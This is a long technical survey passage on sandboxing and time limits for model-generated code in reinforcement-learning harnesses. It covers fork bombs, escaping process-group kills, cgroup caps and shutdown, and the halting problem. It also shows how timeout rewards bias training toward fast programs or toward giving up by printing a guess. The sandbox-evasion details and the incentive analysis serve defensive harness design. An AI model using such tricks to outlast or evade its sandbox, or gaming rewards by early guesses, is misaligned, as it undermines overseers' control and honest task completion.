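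The case against the older tools is strong, because most of the failures follow from documented operating system rules, and the researchers met some of these failures in real competitions. It applies directly to generated programs, which can also start child processes. But the paper assumes that programs do little reading and writing, need no network and don't try to interfere with the measurement, and these assumptions don't fit generated programs. It also argues that large log files need no limit, since they mainly slow down the program that writes them. That may be reasonable for a verifier that experts have tested for years, but not for generated programs, whose output can crash the harness.

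A harness needs control groups and some further limits. `ulimit` is useful for limiting file size, which control groups don't do, and as a backup if the group's settings are wrong. It shouldn't be the only safeguard or the source of measurements.

Other work on the machine can still affect a program's CPU time when the program runs in a control group. When Beyer and colleagues ran two copies of a verifier on the same physical core, total CPU time rose by 53% compared with running them on separate cores.

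The slides from 2026 keep the six requirements unchanged, but the hardware has become more complicated. A single processor may now contain up to three types of core with different speeds, so a program's CPU time depends on which type it runs on. The slides also give an example of poor isolation, in which files left in a user's home folder made one tool start ten seconds more slowly on some machines. The tool's developers didn't know about the delay, which would have caused a timeout by itself under a ten-second limit.

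### Settings in recent training systems

Published limits for generated code are much lower than those at SV-COMP. *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) trains three models together, one to write tasks, one to solve them with Python, and one to write programs that check the solutions. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops, measures or marks them. The *Sandbox Fusion Example*, a guide for the widely used training library verl, shows how to connect the library to a separate service that runs generated code. The sandbox with the 64 MB file limit comes from Klear-CodeTest, which is mainly a method for producing tests. The table also includes the code-training study whose time limit depends on a known solution.

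| Source | Time limit | Memory limit | Files | When a program exceeds a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | CPU time, no value given | Address space and data segment, no values given; 256 MB for the stack | 64 MB per file | The process ends |
| Liao and colleagues | 10 s wall-clock per call | 512 MB per call | No access outside the working folder | The sandbox kills the call and records a failure |
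| Song and colleagues | 15 s wall-clock per call by default | None given | Separate working folder for each instance | The sandbox stops the run, reports a timeout and restores the last successful state |
| verl | None given | 1,024 MB per sandbox by default | None given | Not described |
| *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* | 10 to 30 s, depending on the task | Limited, no value given | None given | Not described |

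The difference between a 512 MB and a 1,024 MB memory limit can decide whether a program passes. A common way to find all prime numbers up to 100 million starts by creating a list of 100 million true-or-false values, written in Python as `[True] * 100_000_000`. At 8 bytes per entry, the list takes 800 MB, which would exceed the 512 MB limit in UnifiedPlayers but fit within verl's default of 1,024 MB. A more compact array would take 100 MB and fit within both.

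The figures may also refer to different kinds of memory. Liao and colleagues don't specify whether their 512 MB refers to address space or to physical memory. A program that reserves 2 GB of address space but uses only 200 MB of physical memory would exceed the limit in the first case and stay within it in the second.

CodeDance's sandbox guards against programs that wait by disabling functions that ask for user input. A program that called one of these would otherwise run for the full 15 seconds while using almost no CPU time.

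Limits that look small add up when many programs run. The example settings for verl allow 256 simultaneous requests. If every program used its full 1,024 MB, the service would need 256 GiB of memory. In UnifiedPlayers, the model makes eight attempts at each task. Four checking programs examine the original and five altered versions of each attempt, for a total of 192 runs per task. If every run reached the ten-second limit, running them one after another would take 32 minutes. Liao and colleagues run the checks in parallel, which shortens the wait but increases the memory needed at any moment.

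The same program can pass its tests in one sandbox and fail in another. Fu and colleagues ran known Python solutions to 8,234 problems in their own sandbox and in Firejail, a common alternative. In their sandbox, 7,058 solutions passed and the tests took about 10% less time than in Firejail, where 6,851 passed. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to resource limits, because the sandboxes also differ in the system calls they allow and in how they isolate files. Fu and colleagues had not yet tested their sandbox in reinforcement learning.

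### A time limit that depends on the task

A fixed limit treats all tasks alike, although some need much more computation than others. The adaptive rule in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* starts from the running time of a reference solution, a program known to be correct:

time limit = clamp(3 × reference time, 10 s, 30 s)

The clamp function keeps the result between 10 and 30 seconds. The study takes this approach from programming contests.

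| Reference time | Three times the reference | Time limit | Limit divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 10 s | 50 |
| 5 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| 20 s | 60 s | 30 s | 1.5 |

The multiplier of 3 applies only to reference times between 3⅓ and 10 seconds, and below that range the limit is always 10 seconds. If most reference solutions finish in a fraction of a second, as is common for programming exercises, the limit is in practice fixed at 10 seconds, and a candidate can be dozens of times slower than the reference and still pass.

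Once the reference time exceeds 10 seconds, the margin shrinks as that time grows. A candidate for the 20-second task may take at most one and a half times as long as the reference. A correct program that takes twice as long fails, though the same ratio would pass easily on the two lighter tasks. A reference solution that needed more than 30 seconds would time out. For tasks without a reference solution, the rule sets a limit of 10 seconds, so a task whose fastest solution needs 12 seconds becomes impossible.

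The margin also has to absorb delays the program doesn't cause. Suppose someone measures the reference times on a quiet machine, and training later slows every program to half its speed. The 5-second reference then takes 10 seconds, which is within its 15-second limit, but the 20-second reference takes 40 seconds and fails.

Without the upper bound, the 20-second task would have a limit of 60 seconds and the same threefold margin as the 5-second task, but the harness would wait longer for every runaway. A training run in the study generates 16 programs for each of 64 tasks at each of 768 steps, a total of 786,432 programs. If 1% of them never ended, and each reached its limit only once, the harness would wait about 22 hours for them with a limit of 10 seconds, 66 hours with 30 seconds and 131 hours with 60 seconds. Parallel workers would share this time, but a worker could not test another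 program while it waited.

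## Stopping a process explosion and cleaning up afterwards

A fork bomb can fill a machine long before an ordinary time limit ends it. Suppose every process in a program starts one more process every 10 milliseconds. The total then doubles every 10 milliseconds:

number of processes after *t* milliseconds = 2<sup>*t*/10</sup>

After 15 doublings, or 0.15 seconds, one process has become 32,768, which was for many years the default ceiling on process IDs in Linux. On 64-bit systems an administrator can raise the ceiling to 4,194,304, or 2<sup>22</sup>, but the fork bomb reaches that after seven more doublings, which take 0.07 seconds, long before a typical time limit of 10 seconds expires.

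In practice, growth slows once every processor is busy. If starting a process takes 10 milliseconds of CPU time, a machine with 64 cores can start at most 6,400 processes per second, so the fork bomb needs about five seconds to reach 32,768 processes, which is still only half the time limit.

A memory limit may not stop a process explosion, because a new process shares its parent's physical memory until one of them writes to it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a fork bomb is likely to use up the number of processes the system allows before it reaches a memory limit, so control groups have a separate limit on the number of processes.

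Programs that cause process explosions are older than Linux. The entry *wabbit* in Cool Jargon of the Day mentions RABBITS, reported in 1969 on a Burroughs 5500 at the University of Washington, and Wabbit, reported around 1978 on an IBM System/360. Wabbit made two copies of itself each time it ran and eventually crashed the system. The entry describes Wabbit as "legendary" and leaves open whether RABBITS inspired it, so the details may be partly folklore.

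### Two caps on the number of processes

The older cap applies to the number of processes a user account has. A harness can set it with the shell command `ulimit -u` before it starts a candidate. The kernel then refuses to create a process for the candidate if the account has already reached the cap.

The process limit counts everything the account is running, so candidates under the same account share it. Suppose 32 candidates run under one account, each with a limit of 200. If one of them is a fork bomb, the account reaches 200 processes in less than a tenth of a second, and none of the other 31 can start a process until the harness removes the bomb. A correct program that needs a helper process during that time fails. The harness can prevent this by giving each candidate its own account.

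According to the Linux manual, the kernel doesn't enforce this cap for the administrator account (root) or for processes with certain administrator privileges. Programs in containers often run as root, so the cap may have no effect there.

The control-group cap counts only the processes in one group. If each candidate has its own group, a fork bomb can use up only its own group's allowance. The cap also applies to root. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* page gives an example in which a shell in a group with a cap of two tries to run two commands connected by a pipe. The shell counts as one process, so there is room for only one of the commands, and the shell reports that it can't create another process. Moving the shell into a subgroup with no cap of its own doesn't help, because the strictest cap in the hierarchy applies.

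New groups have no cap by default, so the harness must set one before the candidate starts. It must also prevent the candidate from writing to the group's settings files, because a candidate running as root could otherwise raise its own cap.

Both caps count threads as well as processes. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, usually loads another library that starts one thread per core. On a machine with 64 cores, `import numpy` can therefore add 64 threads to the count, so a cap of 50 would break many correct programs. A cap of a few hundred leaves room for them and still stops a fork bomb almost immediately.

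### What a capped program experiences

When a program reaches the cap, its existing processes keep running and only requests for new ones fail. In Python, trying to start a process then raises a `BlockingIOError`, and trying to start a thread raises a `RuntimeError` with the message "can't start new thread".

After reaching the process cap, a program that divides its work among helper processes may continue with fewer of them and still print the right answer. Another program may crash the first time it fails to start a new process. In a fork bomb, whenever one copy ends, another can start a replacement, so the group stays at the cap and keeps the processors busy until the harness stops it.

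The harness can't tell from the exit status and running time alone that a program hit the process limit. A fork bomb that runs until the time limit looks like a slow program, and a program that crashes when it hits the process limit looks like one with an ordinary bug. The control group's `pids.events` file counts how often the kernel refused to create a process. If the count is above zero and the candidate failed, "process limit reached" is usually a better label than "timeout" or "crash". If the candidate still passed its tests, the harness should record a pass.

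The count can also rise because of a cap higher up in the hierarchy. For example, all the candidates' groups may share a parent group with its own cap, and one candidate may have used up most of it. The harness can check for this by reading `pids.peak`, the largest number of processes the candidate's group has had. If that number is far below the group's own cap, a cap higher up caused the refusal, and the harness should run the candidate again.

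The error label matters most when a model reads it and tries again. A model told that execution took too long is likely to look for a faster algorithm, which won't fix a script that keeps starting new copies of itself.

### Why killing the started process is not enough

This candidate starts a helper that sleeps for an hour, and then enters an endless loop:

```python
import subprocess

subprocess.Popen(["sleep", "3600"])
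while True:
    pass
```

After ten seconds, the harness sends SIGKILL to the process it started. The loop ends, but the helper keeps running, because killing a parent process doesn't kill its children by default. If the harness started the candidate through a shell, even the loop may survive. According to Python's *subprocess* documentation, the process ID then belongs to the shell, so the signal may kill only the shell and not the program it started.

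Surviving processes can cause false timeouts for later candidates. Beyer and colleagues report several problems with complex tools, including leftover subprocesses that occupy cores and memory.

The sleeping helper in the example uses almost no resources, but it can make the harness hang. When the candidate started the helper, the helper inherited the pipe through which the candidate sends its output to the harness. The harness sees the end of the output only when every process that can write to the pipe has closed it or ended. The Python documentation recommends the following pattern, shown here with a ten-second limit:

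```python
try:
    output, errors = process.communicate(timeout=10)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    process.kill()
    output, errors = process.communicate()
```

The `communicate` function reads until the end of the output, and the second call has no time limit. Because the helper still has the pipe open, the harness waits another 3,590 seconds after killing the candidate.

Python's developers have known about this problem for years. Stinner (2019), in *subprocess.run timeout does not function if shell=True and capture_output=True*, described it on Windows. Sun (2021), in *proc communicate not exiting on python subprocess timeout using PIPES*, pointed out that `communicate` can also block indefinitely on Unix-like systems and that the example in the documentation, which is still there, needs correcting. On Linux, Python's simpler `run` function now skips the second read and reports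 the timeout promptly, but still kills only the process it started.

The open pipe can also turn a correct answer into a timeout. If a candidate prints the right answer and exits but leaves a helper running, the first `communicate` call waits for the helper until the ten seconds are over. In a similar case discussed on the Python bug tracker, `communicate` raised a timeout error even though the user's program had already exited. The harness should therefore end all remaining processes before it waits for the last of the output, and should put a time limit on that wait.

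### Reaching every process

The simplest improvement is a process group, which lets the harness send one signal to many processes. In Python, the option `start_new_session=True` starts the candidate in a new session and process group, and its children normally stay in that group. Otherwise the candidate would share the harness's group, and the signal would kill the harness too. Older code often creates the group through the `preexec_fn` option, which can deadlock in a harness with several threads, according to the documentation.

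Signalling the process group stops the sleeping helper, but a process can leave its group without special permission. A reader commenting on *Killing processes that don't want to die* (2018), an article on the Linux news site LWN, noted that a fork bomb could do this to avoid the signal. Ordinary programs do it too. If a candidate starts a web server with `start_new_session=True` to test it, the server gets its own group, and the harness's signal doesn't reach it.

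Another approach is to list the candidate's processes and kill them one by one. The Xen Project's *Killing Processes that Don't Want to be Killed* shows why this is unreliable, with student programs in an automated grading system as one example of code that needs it. In the article's demonstration, a process starts a copy of itself and exits, and the copy does the same. A harness that tries to kill this program might do the following:

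- At 0 milliseconds, it reads the list of processes and finds number 501.
- At 1 millisecond, process 501 starts process 502 and exits.
- At 2 milliseconds, the harness sends SIGKILL to process 501, which has already ended.

Process 502 was not on the list, so the program continues. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on which side acts first. A faster harness stops the program more often but can still fail. In the Xen Project demonstration, the standard `killall` command often found no process to kill, and the system monitor showed a load of about 50% with no process obviously responsible.

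Few of this program's processes exist at any moment, so it never reaches a reasonable process cap. A per-process CPU limit doesn't stop it either, so the harness has to limit the control group's total CPU time or the wall-clock time.

A fork bomb at its process limit has a similar advantage over a harness that kills processes one at a time. Another comment on *Killing processes that don't want to die* explains that each kill frees a place that another copy can fill immediately. The commenter proposes pausing all the processes before killing any, but another reader replies that a process can wake the others with a signal.

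The kernel can pause, or freeze, a whole control group, and its members can't undo this with such signals. The harness could then kill them without hurrying. But mezcalero (2021), writing as a developer of the service manager systemd, objected in *A "kill" button for control groups* that freezing is slow because the caller has to wait for it to finish. In the first version of control groups, the caller also had to keep checking whether freezing had finished.

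A process-ID namespace gives the candidate's processes their own numbering, starting at 1. According to the Linux manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*, when process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace and prevents new ones from being created there. A process can't leave the namespace it started in. The harness can therefore stop them all by sending SIGKILL to process 1, which can't block that signal when it comes from outside the namespace.

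This rule does not cover containers that share a process-ID namespace with the host machine, or helper processes that should end with a container but run outside its namespace. *cgroup* (Brauner, 2021), the kernel patch that introduced a kill command for control groups, mentions both cases.

The kill command covers these cases because it applies to the whole control group, whatever namespace each process is in. The harness writes 1 to the group's `cgroup.kill` file. The kernel then marks the group as being killed, sends SIGKILL to every process in it and its subgroups, and removes the mark. If a process starts a copy in the meantime, the kernel sees the mark as it finishes creating the copy and kills it before it can run any of the program's code. New copies therefore can't escape as they can with `killall`. The kernel also prevents processes from moving between groups during the operation.

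The harness must be outside the group because, as Brauner notes, the command also kills its caller if the caller is a member. The command requires Linux 5.14 or later. On an older system, a harness can set the group's process cap to 0 to prevent new processes from starting, then list and kill the members until none are left.

### Dead processes that nobody collects

A dead process keeps an entry in the process table until its parent reaps it, and programmers call such a process a zombie. According to the Linux manual page *wait(2)*, the entry is a small record of the process ID, exit status and resource use. Sending SIGKILL to a zombie does nothing because it is already dead.

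In Python, a harness reaps the process it started by calling `wait` on it. If a parent process ends before its children, the kernel gives them a new parent, usually process 1, which reaps them automatically on an ordinary Linux machine. The Mac has a similar rule, which is why thousands of dead processes disappeared as soon as the user killed the ChatGPT application that had failed to reap them.

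In a container with its own process-ID namespace, process 1 is the first program that started there, often a placeholder such as `sleep infinity` or a small server that runs an agent's commands. These programs may not reap processes they didn't start. Suppose a sandbox has a cap of 1,000 processes, and each command leaves behind one orphaned process that soon ends. If process 1 doesn't reap these orphans, they remain as zombies and count towards the cap. After about 1,000 commands, the agent's commands start to fail for a reason unrelated to what the model wrote, even though almost nothing in the sandbox is still running.

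The usual remedy is to make process 1 a small program that starts the real one and reaps any orphans. Docker, a widely used container system, adds such a program with its `--init` option. Alternatively, a process further down the process tree can register as a "subreaper", and the kernel then gives it any orphans among its descendants. A parent can also tell the kernel to discard each child's record as soon as the child ends, but the parent then loses the exit statuses, which a harness needs for its verdicts.

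When a harness sends a command into a running container from outside, the command's parent can be a process outside the container, and that process then has to reap it. Zombies are less of a problem in short-lived sandboxes, because shutting down the whole namespace also clears the dead processes inside it.

### A complete shutdown

Before the candidate starts, the harness creates a control group for it, sets the caps, and gives it a process-ID namespace with a process 1 that reaps orphans. The harness stays outside the group and reads the candidate's output continuously, up to a fixed maximum. When the candidate reaches a limit, the harness does the following:

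1. It notes which limit triggered the shutdown.
2. It writes 1 to `cgroup.kill`.
3. It waits until the `populated` entry in the group's `cgroup.events` file changes from 1 to 0, which means that no live process is left. The kernel can notify the harness of the change, so the harness doesn't have to keep checking.
4. It calls `wait` to reap the process it started and collect its exit status.
5. It reads any output still in the pipe and closes the pipe. With every process in the group dead, the end of the output normally arrives at once.
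6. It reads the group's counts of refused processes, out-of-memory kills and CPU time, and chooses a label.
7. It deletes the candidate's temporary files and removes the group.

Step 3 needs its own time limit, perhaps five seconds, because a process that is waiting for a faulty disk or network drive may not end until the operation finishes, even after SIGKILL. If the group still isn't empty when the time runs out, the harness should report the fault and stop sending candidates to that machine. Otherwise the next candidate would share the machine with any process that is still running.

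Step 4 is necessary even when step 3 succeeds. The Linux kernel documentation defines an empty group as one without live processes, so the harness can remove a group that contains only zombies while their records remain in the process table. If a harness left one zombie for each of the 150,000 programs in an Agnostics training run, it would pass the old ceiling of 32,768 before the run was a quarter complete.

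Removing the group deletes its counts, so a harness that did this before step 6 could no longer tell whether a timeout had begun as a process explosion. The removal is also a useful final check, because Linux will not remove a group that still has live processes.

The harness can stop a process explosion before the time limit. With a cap of 100 processes, the fork bomb that doubles every 10 milliseconds reaches the cap in 0.07 seconds and could then keep the processors busy for almost ten more seconds. The kernel can notify the harness when the count in `pids.events` rises. Stopping the candidate at the first refusal would save the most time, but it would end programs that could have finished with fewer helpers. A compromise is to stop a candidate if the kernel is still refusing it new processes a second later.

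## Why programs must be cut off, and how the cut-off favours fast ones

A harness needs a time limit because no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The limit also stops slow programs, so training a model on the results favours fast ones, whether or not the developers want that.

### The halting argument

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that is always right. It returns `True` if program `p` stops on input `x`, and `False` if `p` runs forever. A few lines are enough to build a program that defeats it:

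```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return
```

Here `p` is the text of a program. `contrary` uses `halts` to find out whether `p` would stop if it received its own text as input, and then does the opposite. The contradiction appears when `contrary` runs on its own text:

- If `halts` returns `True`, `contrary` enters the endless loop and never stops.
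- If `halts` returns `False`, `contrary` skips the loop and stops at once.

Either answer is wrong, so a `halts` function that is always right can't exist.

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) proved that no procedure can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The paper didn't discuss halting, and its machines were meant to run forever. Textbooks usually credit Turing with the halting result, which is equivalent because a program can print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) traces this history.

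The argument rules out only a checker that is right about every program and every input. A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible, and it can catch many endless loops. For example, it could look for loops whose condition depends only on variables the loop never changes and that have no other exit. This check would catch, before the program runs, the faulty loop that never adds 1 to `i`.

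A programming language can also make endless loops impossible. If every loop goes once through a list of fixed length, and no function can call itself, every program ends. Such a language can't express every useful program, and its programs may still take far too long. Six nested loops over a list of 1,000 items make 10<sup>18</sup> passes, which would take about 32 years at a billion passes per second.

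Real computers have finite memory, which offers another way around the argument. Powell (2009) summarises a proof that endless running on such a machine is detectable in principle. If a program receives no outside input and returns to exactly the same state of memory and processor, it will repeat the same steps forever. A program that has run for more steps than the machine has states must have repeated one. But 1 GB of memory alone has 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, so nobody can wait that long. Comparing states can still detect short cycles. The loop with the unchanged `i` returns to the same state after every pass, though it wouldn't if it also counted its passes.

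It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will halt. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, mentions a program of 7,780 bits, less than a kilobyte, that runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. A perfect halting checker could settle the hypothesis by examining this one program.

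### The chance of stopping after a long run

A program that has run for a long time is less likely to stop than one that has just started. Calude and Stay illustrate this with a toy machine that has eight programs, six that eventually stop and two that run forever.

| Steps so far | Programs still running | Programs among these that stop later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
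| 14 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

On this machine, a limit of 16 steps would never cut off a program that would eventually stop by itself. Every program length has its own critical time like this, because there are only finitely many programs of that length, and one of those that stop must take the longest. But no general method can compute the critical time, since such a method would solve the halting problem.

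Calude and Stay prove a weaker result that does give a computable limit. They assume that running times follow a known probability distribution, which makes very long times rare. For any error rate, one can then compute a time after which the chance that a program will still stop is below that rate. The result depends heavily on the assumption, and nobody knows the right distribution for programs that a model writes.

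Calude and Stay also prove that, after a certain number of steps, a program can stop only at a few widely scattered times. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that number is more than 2<sup>200</sup>. They call such computations hopeless. A limit of ten or thirty seconds is therefore based on experience with similar tasks.

### Levin's universal search

Dividing time among many programs makes it possible to search through them without knowing which ones stop. Schmidhuber, who later developed a search method from this idea, credits the idea to Leonid Levin's 1973 and 1984 papers and notes that Levin attributed similar ideas to Leonard Adleman. The method works for problems where a computer can quickly check an answer, such as finding the factors of a number.

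Universal search runs in phases, and each phase has twice the time budget of the previous one. In phase *i*, a program that is *l* bits long may run for

2<sup>*i*</sup> × 2<sup>−*l*</sup> steps.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the budget. An endless loop has to stop once it uses up its share, so it can't block the other programs. If no program's text is the beginning of another's, the shares add up to at most the whole budget.

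A program that needs *t* steps, including the check of its answer, succeeds in the first phase where 2<sup>*i*</sup> is at least 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*. Suppose three programs can solve the same problem:

| Program | Length | Steps needed | 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* | Succeeds in phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 20 |
| B | 12 bits | 100 | 409,600 | 19 |
| C | 15 bits | 100 | 3,276,800 | 22 |

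The search finds B first. B is longer than A but ten times as fast, and it is as fast as C but three bits shorter. Each extra bit counts against a program as much as doubling its running time. This preference for short, fast programs is deliberate, because it keeps the total search time within a fixed multiple of the time the best program needs.

That multiple is enormous for programs of ordinary size. Hutter's *The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems* describes Levin's search as the fastest method for inverting functions "save for a large multiplicative constant". For a program of 100 characters, or 800 bits, the constant is about 2<sup>800</sup>. Hutter's algorithm reduces the multiplicative constant to 5 by running only programs that come with a proof of correctness, but it also has to search through all possible proofs.

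Most harnesses give short and long programs the same time limit, a cruder rule than Levin's. They also reject slow programs permanently, whereas universal search gives every program more time in each later phase. A correct program that needs eleven seconds will fail under a ten-second limit however often the harness runs it.

### Random programs and capped loops

Researchers in genetic programming had to deal with programs that never stop decades before language models wrote code. Genetic programming starts from random programs, keeps those that score well, and changes or combines them to make new ones. Many early systems avoided the halting problem by leaving out loops.

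*On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes* (Langdon and Poli, 2005) defines T7, a simple computer with seven instructions. These include a jump and a conditional branch, so programs can loop, and T7 can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can. The share of random programs that stopped fell towards zero as the programs became longer. According to the paper's analysis, the share of programs with *L* instructions that stop is of the order of 1/√*L*, and those that stop execute around √*L* instructions. Among programs of a million instructions, roughly one in a thousand stops, after executing about a thousand instructions.

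A rough argument gives the same figures. Jumps in a random program of *L* instructions can land anywhere, so after about √*L* steps the program is likely to land on an instruction it has already executed, and then it often repeats the same path. To stop, it has to reach the end of its code first. It has about √*L* chances to hit that one position out of *L*, so its probability of stopping is about √*L*/*L*, or 1/√*L*. Poli and Langdon (2006), in *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, developed a more exact model that fitted their experimental data and gave estimates for programs with millions of instructions.

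These figures show how rarely long programs stop when nothing favours stopping. The few that do stop run only briefly, since a thousand instructions take about a millionth of a second on a modern processor. The figures don't apply to programs written by language models, which learn from code that people designed to stop.

Some genetic programming systems limit how long a program can run, and others restrict the language so that every program ends. The system in *Optimising Optimisers with Push GP* (2019) evolves search methods and lets each program execute at most 100 instructions per move. O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014), in *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, tried to evolve a sorting program in a language whose loops could only go through the input list. The longest training list had 20 numbers, so the body of two nested loops could run at most 400 times.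 With a ready-made function for swapping two numbers, all 100 runs that allowed nested loops found a working program. Runs that allowed loops only one after another never did, so too strict a limit on loops can rule out the solution.

A third option is to allow general loops but cap the number of passes. Li, in *An Analysis of Explicit Loops in Genetic Programming*, tested such caps on several tasks, including steering a simulated ant and visiting every square of a grid. A higher cap increased the CPU time for each evaluation, but the search needed fewer evaluations to find a solution. Over a wide range of caps, the total CPU time was lower than without loops, so the limit that minimises CPU time for a single program doesn't always minimise it for the whole search. With loops, the system also solved some problems that it couldn't solve otherwise.

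Teller's approach doesn't wait for programs to stop. The system can read a program's current answer from the program's memory at any time, so an unfinished program still gets credit for what it has found so far. A harness that waits for printed output usually has nothing to score after a timeout.

How a system handles rejected programs can change what evolves. Some genetic programming systems limit program size and, when a new program is too large, put a copy of its parent into the population instead. Parents close to the limit produce oversized offspring most often, so the system copies them most often, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized programs the worst possible score removes this side effect.

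### How a time limit changes the expected reward

Consider a reward of 1 for a program that is correct and finishes within the time limit *L*, and 0 for anything else. The average reward for a given way of solving the task is then:

expected reward = P(correct) × P(time ≤ *L*, given correct)

Suppose a model can use two methods for a task. The simple, slow method gives a correct program 80% of the time, but only half of those programs finish within the limit, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The complicated, fast method gives a correct program only 60% of the time but always finishes within the limit, so its expected reward is 0.6. Training will favour the fast method, although it produces more wrong programs. The slow method would have the higher expected reward only if more than 75% of its correct programs met the limit.

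Time limits also favour fast programs in search. FunSearch discards programs that exceed the limit, so a slow but correct program never becomes the starting point for a better one.

The probability of finishing in time depends on the machine too. Suppose a task has 60 tests, and in each test a correct program has a 0.5% chance of a false timeout. If these delays are independent, the program passes all the tests with probability

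0.995<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.74.

A correct program would then receive a reward of 0 about a quarter of the time. With only five tests, it would pass 97.5% of the time, so false timeouts on the same machine fail correct programs much more often when a task has many tests. For a correct program to pass 60 tests 99% of the time, the false-timeout rate would have to fall to about one in 6,000 per test.

For a given average rate of delays, a correct program is most likely to fail when delays affect each test independently. In practice, delays often come in bursts, when another job slows the whole machine for a while. If a burst affected either all 60 tests or none, a correct program would still pass 99.5% of the time. Bursts may also affect many candidates at once, which makes the error harder to average out.

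Rerunning each timed-out test would help if the delays were independent. A test would then fail only if both runs timed out, which has a probability of 0.005 × 0.005, and the chance of passing all 60 tests would rise to about 99.85%. Rerunning a test while the machine is still overloaded would help much less.

False timeouts also favour fast programs. Suppose the limit is ten seconds and a busy machine doubles every running time. A program that normally takes four seconds will still finish in time, but one that normally takes six will be cut off, even though it would have met the limit on an idle machine.

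### The effect within a group of attempts

Many training methods compare attempts at the same task with each other. *R³L* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to reflect and retry, credits this approach, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to Shao and colleagues in 2024. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), on training models to answer questions about videos, gives the usual formula for the advantage of attempt *i*:

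*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *m*) / (*s* + *ε*)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the mean reward in the group, and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of their average squared distance from the mean). The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

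Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task. Two are correct and fast, two are correct but slow, and four finish quickly with a wrong answer. If the slow programs time out and a timeout scores 0, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each fast correct program gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and every other program gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

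| Treatment of the slow correct programs | Mean | Standard deviation | Fast correct | Slow correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, with a reward of 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Allowed to finish under a generous limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Masked and left out of the statistics | 0.33 | 0.47 | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |

With the strict limit, training discourages slow correct programs exactly as much as wrong ones. Because success looks rarer than it is, training also pushes harder towards fast programs and discourages wrong answers less than it would under a generous limit. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation, which changes the first row slightly, to +1.62 and −0.54.

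Masking removes the penalty for slow correct programs but only part of the advantage of fast ones. Training still reinforces the fast programs but not the slow ones, so the fast method tends to become more common. Software can also mask an attempt but keep its reward of 0 in the group's statistics. The fast and the wrong programs then get +1.73 and −0.58, as they do without masking.

The harness usually can't distinguish a slow correct program from an endless loop, so masking removes both. If two of the four wrong programs had been endless loops, training with masking wouldn't have discouraged them. A timeout label can also cover other faults. Zheng and colleagues point out that a program that would eventually have run out of memory counts as a timeout if it reaches the time limit first.

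If every correct program is too slow, the model learns nothing about the task from the group. All eight rewards are 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing tasks for reinforcement learning, notes that a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient, the signal used to update the model. Masking doesn't help, because the attempts that remain also have equal rewards. If the limit were long enough for them to finish, two slow correct programs among eight would each have an advantage of +1.73. This loss of signal is likely to be greatest on hard tasks, where a model may find a slow solution long before it finds a fast one.

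A single false timeout can have the same effect. If only one of the eight programs is correct, and it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of its 60 tests because of a delay, there is a 26% chance that the model learns nothing from the group.

### Fast programs, short attempts and early exits

A time limit on a program favours programs that run fast. A limit on the whole attempt also favours attempts with fewer steps, even if every program is fast. This second limit may cover the model's reasoning, its commands and the tests it runs on its own work.

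*EffGen* (2026), on agents built from small language models, describes an evaluation that gives each query five minutes and counts an overrun as a failure. If an agent needs 25 seconds for each command, including the time to decide on it, ten commands take 250 seconds, but adding three more to check the answer would take the total to 325 seconds and the agent would fail. In EffGen, this affects only the agent's score, but the same rule in training would discourage careful checking. A longer limit for each program wouldn't correct this, and might make it worse if programs then used more of the five minutes.

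A different bias arises when a timeout costs more than a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a timeout −*c*. An agent can stop now and be right with probability *g*. If it continues, it will finish correctly with probability *p* and time out with probability *q*. Continuing has the higher expected reward only if

*p* − *c* × *q* > *g*.

Suppose a model that continues has a 30% chance of solving a task (*p* = 0.3) and a 40% chance of timing out (*q* = 0.4), while stopping has an expected score of 0 (*g* = 0). If a solution scores 1 and a timeout scores 0, continuing has an expected score of 0.3. If a timeout scores −1, the expected score falls to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so training favours giving up at once on a task the model could have solved. A program can also give up, by printing a guess just before its time runs out.

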